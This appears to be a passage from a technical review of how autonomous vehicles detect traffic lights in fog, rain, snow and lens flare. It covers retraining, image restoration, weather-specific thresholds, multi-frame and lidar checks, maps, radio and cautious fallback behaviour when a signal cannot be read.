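The effects differed widely around the average. The failure point for sun flare rose from 65% to 92.5% after the first round. In snow, the original detector lasted until 72.4%, while the best retrained version reached only 69.7%. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that the detectors may have been affected by forgetting, in which new training overwrites something a network had already learned.

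The evidence for forgetting is weak. In tests of other detectors, the simulated snow sharply reduced confidence at its weakest setting, and confidence then recovered as the snow got heavier. Real snow would not do that, so the loss in snow may partly reflect a poor simulation. The first round of training also added images of orange cones, which had been scarce, so the weather images may not account for all of the improvement. With only 100 test photographs, the small declines after that round could be due to chance.

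*TigAug* found no such decline. The YOLOv5 detector trained on all twelve changes mostly did slightly better than the detectors trained on only one. But Lu and colleagues added only one amount of altered data, so they could not have found the point at which adding more becomes harmful. A developer who retrains repeatedly should test the detector in each kind of weather after every round, since its average performance can improve while its performance in one kind of weather declines.

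### Cleaning the image before detection

Software can also try to remove haze, rain or flare from an image before the detector processes it. For haze, this means subtracting the airlight and dividing the remainder by the transmission. A lamp 80 m away in fog with an optical range of 100 m has a transmission of 9%, so the division restores its colour but multiplies the sensor's noise by 11. If the optical range were 50 m, the division would multiply the noise by about 120.

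When so little of the signal remains, a neural network has to fill in the colour from patterns it learned in training. The cleaned image may then show a convincing green lamp even though the original contains almost no evidence for it.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, measured how much haze removal helps detection. Removing simulated haze raised YOLOv8's mAP at 0.50 overlap from 54.3 to 80.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. On 4,322 photographs of real haze, the score rose only from 45.3 to 49.3. For another detector, RT-DETR, haze removal added 24.5 points in simulated haze and nothing in real haze.

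Even the four-point gain may not require haze removal. In a separate comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a YOLOv8 without any restoration also scored 49.3 on the real photographs. One possible reason is that this version was trained directly on hazy images.

They argue that detectors respond badly to small errors left by haze removal. By their measure, a detector's output is nearly ten times as sensitive to changes in the image as a haze-removal network's. They therefore trained YOLOv8 to restore hazy images as a side task, with detection and restoration sharing its early layers. This version scored 53.2 on the real photographs. The objects were people and vehicles, which are usually much larger than traffic lights.

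*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) covers smaller objects by adding fog to images of drones, which, like many signals, appear against the sky. The fog mainly caused missed drones and added few false detections. Haze removal recovered some of the missed drones but never restored the clear-weather score. The researchers trained the haze-removal network on fog from their own simulator, so it had the same advantage as the retrained detectors in *TigAug*. Their review of earlier work concludes that training on bad-weather images is generally more effective than cleaning them.

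Hnewa and Radha applied three rain-removal networks to their photographs of real rain and found that the networks made traffic light detection worse. The table gives the average precision for traffic lights.

| Images | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy photographs, unchanged | 20.52 | 41.07 |
| After Deep Detail Network | 20.02 | 40.05 |
| After DeRaindrop | 18.32 | 37.70 |
| After PReNet | 17.40 | 35.49 |

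According to the paper, the networks smooth the edges that detectors rely on, and their designers developed them mostly with simulated rain. All three networks date from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, this is a direct test on real weather and traffic lights, and cleaning the images lowered all six scores.

The evidence on flare removal is mostly example pictures. In *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline* (2023), YOLOv5 misidentified a lens reflection as a traffic light, and detection improved after software removed the flare. *FlareX* (2025) shows bicycles and motorcycles that a detector found only after flare removal. Neither paper reports how often removal helps.

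*PaniCar* (2025) tested four flare-removal methods on video of emergency vehicles with flashing lights. The detectors' average confidence stayed below 0.6 with every method, and the processing often added more than 40 milliseconds per frame. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so software that slow would fall behind the camera.

A traffic lamp is a small bright light, so flare removal could erase it. The 2023 flare-removal method has a separate step that puts light sources back into the cleaned image. A tester would need to check that this step also restores dim signals in their original colour.

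### Changing the confidence threshold with the weather

Bad weather lowers a detector's confidence, so a confidence threshold that works on a clear day may discard many real objects in fog. Taylor and colleagues kept an existing detector, YOLOv8x, and chose a separate threshold for each kind of weather. They used labelled images to find the highest threshold that met this condition:

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.20

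Here n is the number of images and R is the average share of objects missed per image. The extra terms allow for the limited sample. With 128 images, for instance, R can be at most 19.4%. The detector should then miss no more than 20% of objects on average in later images, if they come from the same mix of conditions.

On DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold missed 25.1% of objects in fog. The separate thresholds missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in each kind of weather, so recall in fog rose from about 75% to about 81%, but they also produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image, depending on the weather.

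Reducing misses led to far more false alarms at night. On BDD100K, 28–36% of objects were missed at night when the threshold was chosen for clear days. Reducing the misses to 20% resulted in between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

Taylor and colleagues also combined both kinds of error into one cost:

cost = λ × missed objects + false alarms

λ is the number of false alarms a developer would accept to avoid one miss. On this measure, weather-specific thresholds cost between 0.98 and 1.03 times as much as a single threshold chosen for the same λ, so they brought no real gain. Their higher recall came from accepting more false alarms, which a developer could also do by lowering the threshold for all weather.

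No threshold could recover the 11–18% of objects that the detector never found. The vehicle would also need to detect the weather, and the researchers' software for estimating it from camera images could not reliably identify fog.

The objects in these tests were vehicles, two-wheelers and people. For traffic lights, a lower threshold would probably cause the detector to mistake more tail lights and reflections for signals. This would be less of a problem for a system with a map, because it searches only where the map shows a signal. But the 20% limit covers only missed objects, so a signal found with the wrong colour would count as a success. A developer could accept weak evidence that a signal is present and still require strong evidence that it is green.

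### Five frames are not always five chances

Suppose a detector misses a signal in 10% of the frames a vehicle records as it approaches. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Snow on the camera's lens breaks that assumption, because the same snow blocks the view in all five frames. Suppose it covers the lens on 1% of approaches, and the detector misses 9.1% of frames on the other approaches. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the probability of five misses in a row is just over 1%, about 1,000 times higher. A test that reports only the average single-frame miss rate would give both detectors the same score.

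Apollo 2.0 has a correction step, called the Reviser, that uses earlier frames. When the colour network returns "red" or "green", the Reviser saves that state and passes it on. When the result is "black" or "unknown", the Reviser uses the saved state if the light's state had been certain for some time. It also changes any yellow that follows red back to red until the light turns green, because yellow should come only after green.

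The Reviser fills short gaps well, such as when a snowflake passes in front of the lamp. But it does not stop a single wrong "green" among a series of reds, because it passes on every definite red or green at once. Requiring the same new colour in several frames before accepting a change would catch isolated errors. It would also delay the response to a real change, so a developer might require several frames for a change to green but act immediately on red.

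A saved green also becomes dangerous with age, because the signal may have changed since. Suppose yellow lasts three seconds and the vehicle last saw green one second ago. The signal could have turned yellow just after that frame, so red could begin two seconds from now. At 50 km/h, a vehicle 20 m from the stop line reaches it in 1.4 seconds and can still enter before red. From 40 m away it would need 2.9 seconds, so it should not rely on the old green. In general, a saved green is safe only if:

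age of the last green reading + time to reach the stop line < length of yellow

A saved red has no such limit, since the worst result of keeping it too long is a needless wait.

### Extra cameras and the lidar check

A second camera helps when something affects only the first, such as a raindrop on its cover. It helps much less in fog, which lies between the signal and both cameras, and not at all when snow covers the signal.

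Apollo 2.0 normally analyses an image from only one of its two cameras at a time. It selects the camera without using what the images show, so it could keep using a telephoto camera with a drop on its lens while the wide-angle camera had a clear view. Autoware 2.0.0 instead runs recognition on two cameras and combines the results.

Autoware also uses lidar to check whether something is blocking the camera's view of a signal. According to Autoware's documentation, the software picks hundreds of pixels inside the signal's box and works out where they lie in three-dimensional space. It then uses the lidar points to count how many of those pixels are hidden from the camera. By default, if more than 50% are hidden, the software changes the signal's colour and shape to "unknown" and its confidence to zero.

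This works for a truck, which is solid and reflects laser pulses. It would miss lens flare, which is stray light inside the camera, and a raindrop on the camera's cover, because neither leaves anything in the air for the lidar to measure. It would probably also miss snow on the signal, because the snow is at practically the same distance as the lamp.

In fog, droplets can scatter laser light back to the lidar and create false points near the vehicle. Enough of these points in front of the signal could trigger an "unknown", but their number depends on the lidar and how its software filters weak returns. Fog could wash out a distant lamp without producing enough points to exceed the limit, so the check is not a reliable fog detector.

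The check also uses only lidar points within 50 m, so it would miss a truck 60 m ahead that hides a more distant signal. If lidar data are missing or too old, the software sets the hidden share to zero and treats the signal as unobstructed. A more cautious design would report that it could not make the check.

Autoware's separate check for backlit signals may catch strong glare, but a small coloured ghost in an otherwise normal image could pass both checks.

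### Maps and radio

A detector can use a map to reject some false signals that appear in every frame. Lu and colleagues mention that Tesla's Autopilot once mistook the moon for a yellow light and slowed unexpectedly at highway speed. Comparing more frames would not have helped, because the moon stays in view. A map would have shown that there was no signal on that stretch of road.

Radio is the only safeguard here that does not use the camera, so fog, lens flare and snow on the lamp do not hide its messages. In Autoware, the arbiter component combines radio messages from traffic lights with the camera results.

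A vehicle can use radio only where the intersection has a transmitter, and it still has to match each message to the right lane. If the camera detects green and the radio message indicates red, stopping until they match is safer. When snow covers the signals, even a correctly identified green doesn't ensure that cross traffic will stop, because those drivers may be unable to see their red light.

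### Clean sensors and limits on service

A vehicle can prevent some failures by keeping its sensors clean. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes an automatic cleaning system with heating elements that keeps the cameras, radar and lidar clear. By then the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. Its vehicles also adjust their speed and braking when they detect a slippery road.

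Waymo describes what it has built but gives no figures for how well its vehicles read traffic lights in snow. Cleaning the camera also cannot remove snow from the traffic light, which needs a remedy such as a heated lens on the signal.

An operator can also suspend service in dangerous weather. Waymo sets guidelines for when its vehicles run based on local conditions, and it stopped service twice in the San Francisco area in November 2026. The first pause came on 18 November, after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The second began on 23 November, ahead of a stormy Thanksgiving week (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). The city's mayor said Waymo had agreed to it because of expected heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair,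 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Neither report on the second pause attributes it to trouble reading signals.

A limit based on signal recognition would need a measured visibility below which the vehicle must slow down or stop operating. Pettersen and Zhu propose using the failure points from their tests. Faster R-CNN failed, on average, when simulated fog reached 70% of full strength, and they conclude that relying on the detector in thicker fog would be dangerous.

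The average failure point is a poor safety limit because the detector fails earlier on many images. For Detectron2, another detector the researchers tested, the failure points in fog had a standard deviation of 25.1 percentage points. A safety limit would have to be low enough that the detector rarely fails below it. The researchers also acknowledge that someone must first convert their fog percentages into visibility in metres.

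### What should the vehicle do when it does not know?

If the map shows a signal ahead but the vehicle cannot read it, the safest starting assumption is that it is red. The vehicle should slow down early enough to stop gently while it keeps trying to read the signal.

Slowing down helps in fog because the vehicle can get closer to the light before it must decide whether to stop. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, a vehicle needs about 41 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 18 m from 30 km/h. In fog with an optical range of 50 m, the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera at the stopping distance rises from 9% to 33%. If the lamp is 15 m beyond the stop line, the share rises from 3% to 14%. Slowing down also gives the camera more frames.

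If the vehicle stops at the line, it is 15 m from the same lamp and 41% of the light gets through, so it can probably read the signal. It may still fail to read a signal covered in snow. In that case, it could use a radio message, ask a remote operator for help or choose another route. Treating the signal as a four-way stop would be risky, because the other road may have a green light.

The vehicle therefore needs to distinguish a dead signal from an unreadable one. A clear view of a housing with no lit lamp is evidence of a power failure, while a grey patch in fog is evidence only of poor visibility. Apollo's output "black" does not distinguish these cases, so the planning software would need other information to choose the right response.

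Losing sight of a signal at the last moment is harder to handle. A vehicle 20 m from the line at 50 km/h cannot stop comfortably, and braking hard could cause a rear-end collision. Continuing may be safer if the vehicle detected green recently enough to enter before red, as in the earlier calculation. If it never identified the signal, it should have slowed down long before that point.

Needless stops can also disrupt traffic. If each robotaxi in a fleet of 1,000 passed 200 signals a day and stopped needlessly at 1% of them, the fleet would make 2,000 needless stops a day. In fog, many of these would happen in the same area within a few hours, so the vehicles could block traffic together. Flooding caused the jams that Campbell reported, but vehicles that stopped for unreadable signals could cause similar ones.

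Under Taylor and colleagues' cost formula, if running a red light is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should stop whenever the chance of red is at least 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. An unreadable signal is far above that limit, since many signals are red about half the time. The decision is harder when the detector reports green with high confidence, because even a 99% chance of green is too low to proceed. To tell whether the chance has reached 99.9%, the vehicle needs confidence scores that stay accurate in fog. In Taylor and colleagues' tests on real fog, 17% of the boxes with a predicted probability near 9.1% were real objects, almost twice the predicted share.
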